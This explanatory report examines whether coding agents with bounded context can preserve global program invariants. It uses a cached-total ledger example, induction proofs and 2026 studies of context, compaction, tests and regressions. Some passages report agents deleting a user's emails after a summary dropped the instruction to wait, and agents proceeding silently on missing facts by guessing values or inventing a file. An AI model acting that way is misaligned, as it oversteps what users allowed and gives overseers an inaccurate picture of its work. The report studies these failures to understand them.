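# Can coding agents with bounded context preserve global program invariants?

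## What a global invariant is and how an edit can break one

A running program keeps data, such as account balances, the contents of a shopping basket, or a list of who has logged in. The values of all that data at one moment are the program's state, and every operation moves the program from one state to the next. Course notes from MIT define an invariant as a property that holds in every possible state of the running program, provided it held at the beginning.

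An invariant is a property that must hold in every relevant state of a program. It is global if it depends on code or data in more than one module, where a module is a file or group of files that handles one part of the program's work. For example, a cached total, which a program stores to avoid adding it up again, must equal the sum of its parts. A database must write each change to a log before it changes the data, or it cannot recover from a crash. No password may appear in a log file.

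The word "relevant" is needed because an operation that changes both a part and the total has to change one before the other, and the two briefly disagree. This does no harm as long as nothing else reads them at that moment, so programmers usually require an invariant to hold between operations, not during them. The database rule concerns the order of events, so it is a property of the state only if the state includes a record of what the log already contains.

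Often no line of the program states the invariant. The programming blog pragdave gives the example of an accounting system, where debits must balance credits. Every update to the stored transactions has to maintain that balance, but the rule never appears directly in the code because it is a property of the state. Someone who reads one update function will see the arithmetic but not the rule it has to follow.

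### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the representative examples. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* describes a typical job. Asked to fix some failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It repeats this until the task looks complete.

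The model writes each edit using only what it learned in training and the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. In a coding session, the window fills with the conversation, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. When space runs short, Claude Code replaces older material with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. A new session starts without the old conversation and carries over only what a person or the agent wrote in a notes file.

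These windows are now large. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's specification page for a September 2026 model, lists a window of 1 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Google's *Long context* equates 1 million tokens with about 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters per line. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, passed 43 million lines with version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). At Google's rate, the kernel would fill about 860 windows. Real lines are often shorter than 80 characters, so the true number is lower, but it would still be in the hundreds.

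Models also don't use everything in their context window equally well. Their accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, which Anthropic calls "context rot". Google reports that its models can find a single fact in a long text about 99% of the time but do less well when they must find several at once. Preserving a global invariant tends to require finding several, since the relevant facts are in different places.

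Agents search a large codebase and read selected pieces of it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes the agent moving through the file system, searching for text strings and following references from file to file, and advises customers to start it in the subdirectory that the task concerns. It also acknowledges that loading too much context degrades performance, while too little leaves the agent to "navigate blind". *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) identifies a weakness in text search, which finds passages that contain the right words but does not show which function calls which or where a configuration value ends up. An agent may find strong textual evidence at the place where a function is called and never reach the helper function where the fix belongs. In practice, bounded context means that an agent makes each edit using a limited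 amount of text, most of it selected by a search for words.

### A ledger that stops adding up

Suppose a small payments program keeps two customers' balances, 60 and 40, in a module named `accounts`. Another module, `report`, caches their total, 100, because people ask for the total far more often than the balances change. Until now, balances could change only through transfers between the two customers. Transfers don't change the sum, so no code in `accounts` had to refer to the total. Then someone asks a coding agent to add a fee of 5.

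```python
# accounts.py
balances = {"first": 60, "second": 40}

def transfer(source, target, amount):
    balances[source] -= amount
    balances[target] += amount

def charge_fee(name):        # the agent's addition
    balances[name] -= 5

# report.py
cached_total = 100
```

The agent also writes a test that charges the first customer the fee and expects a balance of 55. The test passes, but the balances now sum to 95 and the report still shows 100.

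Every line the agent wrote does what the task asked for, but the agent left out a necessary line, and the reason for that line is in a file it had no cause to open. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an edit in one file is correct only if it stays consistent with facts elsewhere. It defines "coherence debt" as the number of such facts that are neither in the agent's context nor known to the model from training. For the fee function, that number is at least one. The habit that produces this kind of error is fairly common. On manual inspection, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found agents completing functions without looking at the other files those functions depend on.

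### Why the tests may still pass

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with an expected one, so a passing test suite covers only the executions it ran. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) gives the example of a stock counter that must never go negative. The code checks that stock is above zero and then subtracts one. This works with a single caller, but when two callers run the code at the same time with one item left, both can read 1, pass the check, and subtract, which leaves stock at −1. A test suite with only one caller would always pass.

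The gap is even clearer in the ledger. Tests written before the fee function cannot call it directly. An older test could catch the error only if the agent built the fee into a routine that the test already runs and the test then compared the total with the balances. The agent would also have to run that test. Anthropic recommends limiting test commands to the subdirectory that changed, since a full run causes timeouts and fills the context window with irrelevant output. This is sensible for speed, but a test located next to `report` may not run when the edit is in `accounts`.

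That leaves the new tests, which the agent usually writes with the same partial view of the program it had when it wrote the code. If the total was missing from its context when it wrote `charge_fee`, the total was probably still missing when it wrote the test.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) also found this pattern in tests that leading models wrote for real open-source projects. The tests cover what a function should do but rarely check what should stay unchanged. In one task, the researchers replaced the whole body of a function that processes incoming mail with an instruction to return 0. The test from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still passed because it used a scenario in which all the messages had already been seen, so the function was supposed to do nothing and return 0.

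*TestSuiteBench* (2026) measured this by planting faults in programs and counting how many the agents' tests caught. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5%, and every other agent caught less than 40%. Most of the tests were valid, meaning they accepted correct code, but they also accepted much of the incorrect code. The agents wrote these tests from a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Their tests would presumably catch even fewer violations of a rule they couldn't see.

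When an agent's code and its tests share a blind spot, rerunning the tests does not reveal it. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that alternates between writing tests and writing code, reports that in most of the system's failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the researchers' hidden tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared attempts at the same task that ended with the agent's own tests passing with attempts that ended with them failing. The first group passed 52.9% of the hidden tests and the second 47.9%. This five-point difference is only a weak basis for accepting a change.

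Mocks, the simple stand-ins that a test substitutes for other modules, are a further problem. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents add them more often than other contributors do, and warns that such tests may be less effective at checking how real modules interact. A ledger test that replaced `report` with a mock could not detect a stale total.

None of these studies isolates global invariants, so they don't measure how often agents' tests miss one. They do show that passing an agent's own tests is weak evidence that code is correct, even for behaviour the agent was trying to check.

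### Induction over operations

The Invariant Principle, described in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, lets a programmer prove that a property is true in every state a program can reach, without checking each state. A property is preserved if, whenever it is true in some state, it is also true in any state that one operation can lead to. If a property is true in the initial state and is preserved, it is true in every reachable state. The proof is by induction on the number of operations. Jackson (2008) teaches the principle with colours. If a program starts in a green state, and every operation leads from green states only to green states, it stays in green states.

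For the ledger, write *a* and *b* for the balances and *T* for the cached total. The invariant is *a* + *b* = *T*.

- At the start, 60 + 40 = 100.
- A transfer of *x* gives (*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*), which is still *a* + *b*, and *T* has not changed.
- The fee gives (*a* − 5) + *b*, which is *T* − 5, and *T* has not changed.

Before the edit, the initial check and the check on transfers were enough to prove that the ledger would always add up. The fee function invalidates that proof, and calling it once makes the ledger stop adding up. Subtracting 5 from *T* in the same operation would have fixed both problems. In a program with a thousand operations, one that breaks the invariant is enough to remove the guarantee, even if the other 999 preserve it and have been carefully checked.

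A property can be true in every reachable state and still fail to be preserved. Take a counter that starts at 0 and whose only operation adds 2. It will never equal 5, but "the counter is not 5" is not a preserved property, because it is true of 3, and adding 2 to 3 gives 5. To prove that the counter never equals 5, one needs a stronger property, that the counter is always even, which is preserved and rules out 5. So whoever checks an edit may need to know a stronger property than the invariant they care about.

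Induction splits the proof into one piece for each operation. If the other 999 pieces are already in place, an edit that adds one operation needs only one new piece, which might be short. This only works if the checker has the invariant to check against and the other operations still behave as they did before. An operation's behavior can change even if its own code doesn't. Eisele points out that an edit to a shared class (a unit of code that many parts of a program use) may affect callers across the application. For example, if `transfer` relied on a shared function to round amounts, a change to the rounding could make the two halves of a transfer differ by a cent.

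A program called a verifier can do this kind of checking. It checks mathematically whether code meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. The company Certora makes a verifier for programs that run on blockchains. To verify an invariant, it starts as the induction does, by checking that the invariant is true after the code that sets up the initial state has run. But a verifier checks only the rules it is given. Nobody had written down the rule about the total, so a verifier would have passed the fee function, just as the test did.

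### The same problem before there were agents

Human programmers have the same problem. No one can hold 43 million lines in their head, and programmers have broken each other's unstated assumptions for as long as they have worked in teams. The classic response is Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, best known for the principle of information hiding. One expected benefit of modules was that people could study a system one module at a time. Parnas argued that whether they can depends on how the designer divides the system.

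The paper's example is a small indexing program. It reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. Parnas divided the program into modules in two ways. The conventional design follows the flowchart, with one module each for input, rotation, sorting and output. These modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, which pack four characters into each machine word. In the alternative design, each module hides a design decision from the others. Only one module depends on how the program stores its lines, and the others call it to get a character by line, word and position.

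Then Parnas asked what happens when someone changes the storage, say by no longer packing the characters. Every module has to change in the flowchart design, but only one in the information-hiding design. Parnas also judged the flowchart design harder to understand, because the output module's tables made sense only in light of how the other modules worked. Such a system, Parnas wrote, "will only be comprehensible as a whole". Parnas called this judgment subjective, and the paper's evidence is a worked example, not a measurement. Parnas also acknowledged that the many calls between modules in the information-hiding design can slow the program down unless the tools that build it handle those calls specially.

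The ledger has the flaw that Parnas described. If one module held both the balances and the total, and other code could reach them only through that module's functions, the rule connecting them would concern a single module. An agent adding a fee would then be working in the module that contains the total. This is probably the best remedy where it is available, but it doesn't cover every case. Passwords pass through login pages, database connections, error handlers and payment services, nearly all of which also write to logs, and all of that code would not fit in one module. Existing codebases are also already divided into modules.

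### What a bounded view would have to contain

A program satisfies a global invariant, and an agent proposes an edit. The question is whether someone can establish that the edited program still satisfies the invariant by reading only the changed code and a limited amount of other text, where the limit does not grow with the codebase. A yes answer must guarantee that the invariant holds, so a guess that is usually right does not count.

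Coding agents that see only the changed module cannot ensure that an edit preserves global invariants. Suppose two companies have identical copies of `accounts`, but one keeps the cached total while the other adds up the balances each time somebody asks for it. The fee function is wrong at the first company and correct at the second, yet any check that reads only `accounts` must return the same result for both. A more capable model would not help, because the difference between the two programs is not in the text it reads.

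Some information therefore has to come from outside the module, but how little is enough remains an open question. For the ledger, one sentence beside the balances is enough: any code that changes a balance must change the cached total by the same amount. Programmers also have more systematic ways to supply this kind of information, such as contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees, and frame conditions, which list what it may modify. For the rule about passwords, it is much less clear what the sentence would be or where it should go.

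## Which facts an agent has when it edits, and what happens when one is missing

The agent that wrote `charge_fee` had no information about the cached total. Mohammadi and colleagues quantified this kind of gap, then ran experiments that controlled which facts a coding agent had. Most of their tasks are artificial and some of their results come from only a few runs, but the experiments change one fact at a time, which studies of real projects can rarely do.

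### Coherence debt as a formula

The model starts from what Mohammadi and colleagues call a coupled-fact graph. Each point in the graph is a small fact that matters to the task, such as a function's name, a configuration value or an invariant. A line joins two facts if relying on one, or changing it, requires the other to stay consistent. The graph includes connections that a map of file imports would miss, since a test or a sentence in a style guide can link two files that never refer to each other.

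Each edit *e* depends on part of this graph. Write *C*(*e*) for the facts that must all be right for the edit to be correct. An agent can have a fact in two ways. *R* is the set of facts in its recent context, because it read them or because someone put them in the prompt. *K* is the set of facts the model knows from training. In these terms, coherence debt is:

*D*(*e*) = |*C*(*e*) ∖ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

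The symbol ∪ combines the two sets, ∖ removes everything in them from *C*(*e*), and the bars count what remains.

For the fee function, suppose *C*(*e*) has four members:

1. `balances` maps each customer's name to an amount.
2. The fee is 5.
3. `report` has a variable named `cached_total`.
4. That variable must always equal the sum of the balances.

The agent got the first fact from reading `accounts.py` and the second from the task. Training taught the model Python but nothing about a private payments program, so the debt is 4 − 2 = 2. Opening `report.py` would supply the third fact and might let the model guess the fourth. At the company that adds up the balances every time someone asks, the last two facts don't exist, so the same edit has no debt.

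The debt depends on how finely one divides the facts. Treating the variable and its rule as a single fact would give a debt of 1. The debt also depends on the solution, because an agent that removed the cached total would need to know every place that reads it. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge both points. In practice, this makes the formula useful when researchers have written the task and know the full list of facts, but nobody has such a list for a real codebase.

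### Emptying and filling the two channels

Because the formula combines *R* and *K*, it predicts that a fact helps equally whether it comes from the context or from training. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries, so that no model could have learned them in training. Each library had an old and a new API (the names and rules through which other programs use it). The task was to move three files from the old API to the new one, and a program checked the result against 12 requirements.

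In the first condition, the model received a description of the task but no files or tools. None of the 154 trials, which covered seven model families, met any requirements. In the second condition, the prompt also contained the library's change log and the files to edit. Of 300 trials, 299 met at least 9 requirements, and 213 met all 12.

Models unsurprisingly follow rules they have just been given, and the researchers treat the comparison mainly as calibration. The score of zero is more informative because it shows that models could not guess these facts. That result depends on how unusual the facts are. On a fifth invented library, whose new API resembled features of other programming languages, five model families most often got 3 of the 12 requirements right by analogy.

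The next experiment used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. Models partly know this library, whose second version changed many names and rules. When no files were provided, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed the library's parts without changing their behaviour, which made memorised names useless. After this change, 66 of 70 trials, across all seven families, passed the same 24 tests. The 24 tests covered ordinary application code, while the failed tests required the renamed rules.

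Many different models failed in the same place. A model reviewing another model's code may therefore well miss the same invariant if it reads the same material, even if another company trained it. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test reviewers.

Training can also keep an agent from using a fact it has. In 52 further trials, the researchers supplied new names for some of the library's symbols. Agents used the new name correctly for 30% of the symbols when five had changed, and for 18% when ten had. They often mixed old and new names in the same file. The formula counts a supplied name as covered, so it misses this kind of error.

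### Withholding one fact at a time

Mohammadi and colleagues next built tasks in which they knew every dependency. Each task had eight groups of three Python files, and the files in each group depended on a secret number. The first file had to contain the number, the second a value derived from it, and the third a value derived from the second. Each group had four tests, so each task had 32. The researchers removed the number from some groups, and they hid the tests because the tests would have revealed the answers.

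| Secret numbers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

For each missing number, exactly the four tests that relied on it failed. Deleting the file that held the number had the same effect as replacing the file with a placeholder of equal length. A separate series of 30 trials gave averages of 32.0, 24.0, 16.7, 8.0 and 0.0.

Processing more tokens did not make up for the missing numbers. The researchers repeated the test with five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. All five lost about the share of tests that corresponded to the missing numbers, although when nothing was missing, the combination that processed the most tokens used 12.5 times as many as the one that processed the fewest.

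The line is straight partly because the eight groups share nothing, so a number missing from one cannot make another group's files wrong. The experiment does show that agents kept doing the work they had the facts for. A global invariant is a harder case because one fact can matter to many functions. If an agent wrote ten functions that change a balance without knowing about the cached total, it could get all ten wrong.

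### Whether distance in the context matters

A fact can be in the context but far from where the model needs it. Mohammadi and colleagues placed a secret number in the prompt, followed it with irrelevant text, and asked the model to use the number. A Claude Sonnet agent solved 24 of 24 tasks at every distance up to 128,000 characters. Two openly available models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, also solved every task at distances up to 200,000 characters. Without the number, the three models solved 0 of 24, 0 of 80 and 2 of 192 tasks.

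The researchers also tested whether agents keep following rules over a long session. One document stated sixteen invariants, and the agent then received up to 96 unrelated coding tasks. It received each task only after finishing the previous one, so it could not batch them. In all seven trials, the agent obeyed every invariant in every task and never reopened the document, although its context grew to about 140,000 tokens.

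This is hard to reconcile with evidence that models get worse as their context grows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes LONGCODEU, a 2025 test of how well nine models understand long code, which found a substantial decline beyond 32,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured a median drop of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the text they were questioned on grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. *CORVUS* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs reduced performance even when the model retrieved the right information perfectly.

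Part of the disagreement comes from the different context lengths tested. Google's figures imply about four characters per token, so 128,000 characters is roughly 32,000 tokens and 200,000 is roughly 50,000. The distance tests therefore stopped near the length at which scores on LONGCODEU began to fall. *ATLAS* (2026) tested models at up to 1 million tokens, and several lost more than 40% of the retrieval score they had at 128,000 tokens. Many models declined less on code understanding.

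The tasks also differ in difficulty. Repeating one number that stands out from irrelevant text is easy. Every score in the main distance test was at or near the maximum, so a small effect of distance would not have shown up. In a harder version, the Qwen model had to do arithmetic on the number. It solved only 8% to 19% of those tasks, again with no trend by distance.

After the first task in the session with sixteen invariants, the agent's context contained code it had written that followed all the rules. It may have copied that code without recalling the document. In a real codebase, an agent can do this only if the nearby code happens to show the invariant. In the ledger, the nearby code is misleading because `transfer` changes balances without touching the total.

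Agents do worse when there are more rules and the rules change. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 programming projects. Each project had an average of seven rounds of instructions and 91 constraints, some of which replaced earlier ones. The best model broke about 20% of the constraints, and compliance fell as sessions went on. Models had particular trouble with consistency across a whole project, the category closest to a global invariant. Late in a session, they followed rules in a repository's policy file more reliably than rules from the conversation.

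*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) partly supports the finding on distance. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a simple rule that every new or modified function must begin with a certain comment. Neither the rule's position in the instruction file nor the file's length, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, had a detectable effect on whether the agent followed the rule. But the odds that it did fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. McMillan found this decline in an unplanned analysis, and much of it occurred in the first three or four functions.

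*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents making long series of business decisions. Their success fell as the number of dependent steps grew, and it fell more steeply when the context was cut down. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that some models keep following rules that require an action but gradually start breaking rules that forbid one.

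The studies suggest that distance alone has little effect on how well a model uses a single plain fact within about 50,000 tokens. Performance drops when the model has to combine many facts, keep track of changes or carry out many steps, and preserving a global invariant often involves all of these. An agent can therefore make a wrong edit even when the fact it needs is in its context, though an error is almost certain if the fact is missing.

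### When a summary drops the rule

In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, nothing the agent had read left its context. Longer sessions outgrow the context window and rely on summaries, which is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what these summaries omit. In one of their tasks, an agent must rebuild an existing program, and the first message gives three rules that forbid ways of cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule missing from one summary is not restored in later ones.

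Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the users' feature requests, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An invariant is more like the last two kinds, because it limits how the agent may do a task but isn't part of what the user asked for. The loss hardly shows in benchmark scores. For the two models with windows of about 1 million tokens, scores stayed about the same however early compaction began.

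An agent can break an instruction as soon as compaction drops it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In coding sessions built around real GitHub issues, no summariser they tested kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of constraints of all types survived in their real sessions, possibly because stronger models wrote those summaries. Wang and colleagues also tried extracting the constraints into a separate list and attaching it to each summary. This kept over 90% of them in the three settings where they tried it.

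### What agents do when a fact is missing

An agent that lacks a fact could stop and say so. Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often agents do this by deleting all eight files that held the secret numbers and recording how each agent responded.

| Model and harness | Trials | Said it was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 100% |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 25% |
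| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0% |

In most of the other trials, the agent proceeded anyway, for example by guessing a value or leaving a placeholder. In three of its eight trials, Haiku created a missing file with an invented number in it. Each cell has few trials, though a separate set of 96 trials with Haiku gave a similar rate of 13.5%. All four Claude models ran in the same harness, so the differences between them come from the models.

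A model that reliably reports missing facts would help whoever reviews its work. But the agents in this experiment had a strong clue, since the task depended on a file that wasn't there. The ledger gives no such clue, because every file is in place, the task is clear, and the new function runs. Even a model that stopped in all eight trials here might write `charge_fee` without reporting that a fact was missing.

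### Splitting coupled work among subagents

Some harnesses divide a task among subagents, each with its own context. This leaves more room in context for each part, but a fact that one subagent has read may never reach another. Mohammadi and colleagues compared split and unsplit work on a migration whose parts depended on one another. Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 trials when it split the work and in 3 of 3 when it didn't. Claude Code succeeded in 1 of 6 trials with splitting and 1 of 3 without. On twelve independent repairs, both agents succeeded every time with or without splitting, and Claude Code finished 30% faster with subagents.

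The researchers call these results exploratory, because the cells have only three and six trials and one different outcome would change the pattern. The direction of the results still fits the model. If one subagent edits `accounts` and another edits `report`, it is possible that neither has both the balances and the total in its context, and then something else has to keep the two consistent.

The placement of irrelevant material had a similar effect. Long documents that the agents could skip did not reduce success on the migration. Claude Code succeeded in 2 of 3 trials and Codex in 3 of 3. When the irrelevant code was inside the files that the agents had to edit, success fell to 1 of 6 trials for Claude Code and 2 of 6 for Codex. These numbers of trials are also small.

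### When a written rule and the code disagree

The formula treats a fact as either available or not, so it doesn't cover cases where two available sources contradict each other. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard together with existing code that broke it. For example, the standard might require programs to store money as whole cents while the code divided it as decimal fractions. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard wherever the two conflicted, even when the researchers reversed the roles so that the standard required the worse practice and the code used the better one.

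The researchers then tested the effect of an outdated standard. With a correct standard, agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions. When they had no standard and only code that showed the better practice, they chose it in 33%. With a standard that demanded the worse practice, they never chose the better one. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. This conclusion is too strong for a file that is only partly out of date, because deleting it would also remove the rules that are still correct. Correcting the file is better than deleting it or leaving it as it is.

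Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, also found that agents followed written rules over existing code. They asked agents to add a feature to a small web application in one of two equally correct ways. When all the existing code used the way agents don't normally choose, the agents copied it in 359 of 360 trials. A written rule that explicitly took priority over the code made them switch to the other way in 59 of 60 trials, while an example of the desired code did so in 38 of 60.

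The result of 359 of 360 looks inconsistent with the 33% that Mohammadi and colleagues found without a standard. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues instructed the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. The location of the examples also mattered. Agents adopted a pattern in 96% of trials when three example files were for the same part of the application, but in only 4% when the three files were for a neighbouring part.

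This habit of copying nearby code is a problem for the ledger because the closest example for a new function that changes a balance is `transfer`, which correctly leaves the total alone. An agent that imitates `transfer` will write the faulty fee function. One written sentence about the total would probably prevent the error, provided that someone keeps it up to date.

### What agents read in real repositories

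To apply their model outside invented tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues needed something they could observe. For each edited file, they calculated the share of the files it imports, or that import it, that the agent had read shortly before the edit. In 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, this score distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

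The researchers offer two explanations for the null result. The models may already know these popular projects from training and so need to read less, or imports may be a poor guide to which facts an edit needs. On the invented tasks, where the researchers knew the true dependencies, import links covered only 40% of them. The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim that the score could distinguish a clean repository from one padded with irrelevant text, after a larger rerun did not support it. So the null result doesn't refute the formula, but there is no way yet to measure coherence debt in ordinary code.

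For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code an agent would need for each of 1,136 issues in 66 repositories. On a subset of 500 issues, four models from 2025 found 59% to 72% of the necessary files and 31% to 61% of the necessary lines. More elaborate search tools did not consistently beat simple shell commands. Agents also failed to use some of the relevant code they had found. Newer models may well do better.

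An agent could find all the marked code and still break an invariant. The developers chose that code by tracing what a known correct change depended on, and a common check was whether a model could pass the project's tests using only their selection. If the tests did not cover an invariant, the selection could omit the code that reveals it.

A task in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) is closer to the ledger example. The agent sees one change and must identify the other files it affects. For the fee function, the right answer would be `report.py`. In a small pilot on the benchmark's tasks, agents did better when they started with files chosen by a search tool than with random files. They did better still when they started with the correct files, so the search tools had missed useful material.

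### Facts that no file contains

All of these search problems assume that the fact is somewhere in the repository. Suppose an agent reads every line of the ledger program and finds balances of 60 and 40 and the line `cached_total = 100`. The 100 could be a running total, which has to change whenever a balance does, or yesterday's closing total, which has to stay at 100 until the end of the day. The program's text is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it whether the fee function should update the total.

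A larger context window would not help here, because the agent has already read everything. The rule belongs to *C*(*e*), but more reading cannot add it to *R*, so the model can only guess from the name `cached_total`. Zhu and colleagues observe more generally that code shows which design decisions earlier developers made but rarely why, so an agent can't tell whether a pattern reflects a requirement or a preference.

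An agent makes the same faulty edit whether it failed to retrieve an invariant or nobody wrote the invariant down, but the remedies differ. If the agent failed to retrieve it, a better search, a larger context window or a note beside the balances may be enough. If nobody wrote it down, someone who knows the rule has to state it in a comment, a rule file such as AGENTS.md or a form that a program can check. The agent could also ask about the rule if something makes it doubt its first reading.

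An invariant can also move from the first group to the second during a session. The agent can reopen a source file after compaction, but if a user typed a rule only into the conversation and the summary drops it, the agent cannot recover the rule unless the harness saved a copy.

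## Broken invariants in real repositories

When an agent breaks something in a real repository, researchers usually have to infer why. The agent may not have seen a dependency, but agents also break rules they have read, rules they know from training, and rules that no test enforces. Studies from 2026 record failures involving interfaces, backward compatibility, security rules, and the guarantee that a database keeps the data users store in it.

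### Interfaces that two repositories share

Large products often span several repositories. If one program changes the format of the messages it sends, the program that receives them has to change too, so the agreement between them is a global invariant. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 171 such changes from public projects and asked agents to make them. All but six involved exactly two repositories.

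In one example, the login program oauth2-proxy merged several cookies into a single header when it refreshed a session, which made authentication fail. The bug is fixed only if both oauth2-proxy keeps the cookies as a list and Higress, a gateway that forwards web traffic, sends each cookie separately.

To check that every task had this property, the researchers ran the tests for the new behaviour on every combination of old and new repository versions, which is 2^*N* combinations for *N* repositories. They kept a task only if the tests passed when all the repositories were new and failed on every other combination, so an agent cannot pass by repairing only some of the repositories.

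| Model | Tasks solved | Share of failures due mainly to inconsistency between repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 40.7% |

A fifth model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, solved 45.0%. The researchers produced the last column by reading failed runs and assigning each one a main cause. The largest category for every model was inconsistency, which covers incompatible interfaces, message formats or files, including any build failures that result. The next largest for Claude, DeepSeek and GLM was incomplete work, at 25% to 29%. Another 18.8% of DeepSeek's failures broke behaviour that had been correct.

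The agents had every repository on disk, and the task description stated what the repositories had to do together. The categories don't show whether an agent had opened the code in the other repository, so an inconsistency could come from code that the agent never read or from code that it read and misunderstood.

In a second experiment, the researchers split the two-repository tasks into 330 tasks that each required changing only one repository, though both were still available. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose to 64.6% and DeepSeek's to 61.8%. Both models still failed more than a third of the time, so having to change both repositories explains only a small part of their failures. Some of the improvement presumably comes from having less to do, since GPT-6.1 Sol needed 18.5 steps on average instead of 32.9.

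### Kubernetes fixes that stopped too early

The same kind of disagreement can arise inside one repository, between a function and its callers. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published an engineer's experiments from April 2026 with nine real Kubernetes bugs. Kubernetes runs software across many machines, and its codebase has millions of lines. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 received only the description of each bug and had five minutes to write a fix. Depending on the run, it could use a search index of the code, a local copy that it could explore through shell commands, or both. The engineer then compared each fix with the one human contributors had written.

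In one bug, two operations could try to mount the same storage at once, and one of them would get an error. The human fix passed up an error that the caller could recognise, and changed the caller to tolerate that particular case. In all three set-ups, the agent suppressed the error where it arose. For a bug in how Kubernetes sorts container statuses, the agent with only the search index corrected one sorting routine and missed a second. For a networking bug on Windows, the agent fixed the central fault in every set-up but missed necessary changes in a related file.

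Only one of the 27 runs reached the five-minute limit, and the runs with only the search index averaged 76 seconds. The engineer thinks agents stop once the immediate problem looks solved and don't check what else needs to change.

This limits what better retrieval can do. Bug reports describe symptoms, so a report about one sorting routine may give the agent no reason to search for another. But on one bug, compulsory searches led the agent to the part of Kubernetes that evaluates policy, and it wrote a better fix. When the bug report named the right file and function, all three set-ups did well. Search seems to help most when an agent has some idea of what it is missing. To find dependencies it doesn't suspect, it would need something like an automatically generated list of everything that uses the code it changed.

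The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only nine bugs and one model, and CNCF did not publish scores for individual runs. The engineer also used the human fix as the standard, so some "wrong" answers were only different from that fix. For the sorting bug, every agent added a new field when an existing one would have worked, but the new field worked too. The results also generally do not show whether an agent had read the code that it failed to change. The cause is clearer for the storage bug, where two agents saw a partial fix already in the code and assumed the job was finished.

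### Regressions over many edits

Backward compatibility requires that what worked before an edit still works afterwards. Tests of the old behaviour can measure this directly. A test that passed before the edit and fails after it is called a regression.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted regressions over long projects. Each of its 100 tasks covers a stretch of a real Python project's history, on average 233 days and 71 commits. One agent compares the current code with tests from the end of that period and writes up to five requirements. A second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%.

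This is a strict measure, because a single regression counts even if the next round repairs it. Suppose a task takes 20 rounds and each round has the same independent chance of causing a regression. An agent that completes half its tasks without a regression has a 3.4% chance of causing one per round, since 0.966^20 is about 0.5. For an agent that completes a quarter of its tasks without a regression, the chance is 6.7%. An error rate that seems tolerable for a single edit can therefore cause at least one regression in most long projects.

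Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, which is weak evidence that the damage compounds. The study dates from March 2026, and today's models would probably do better, since newer models scored higher on the study's overall measure than older ones from the same company.

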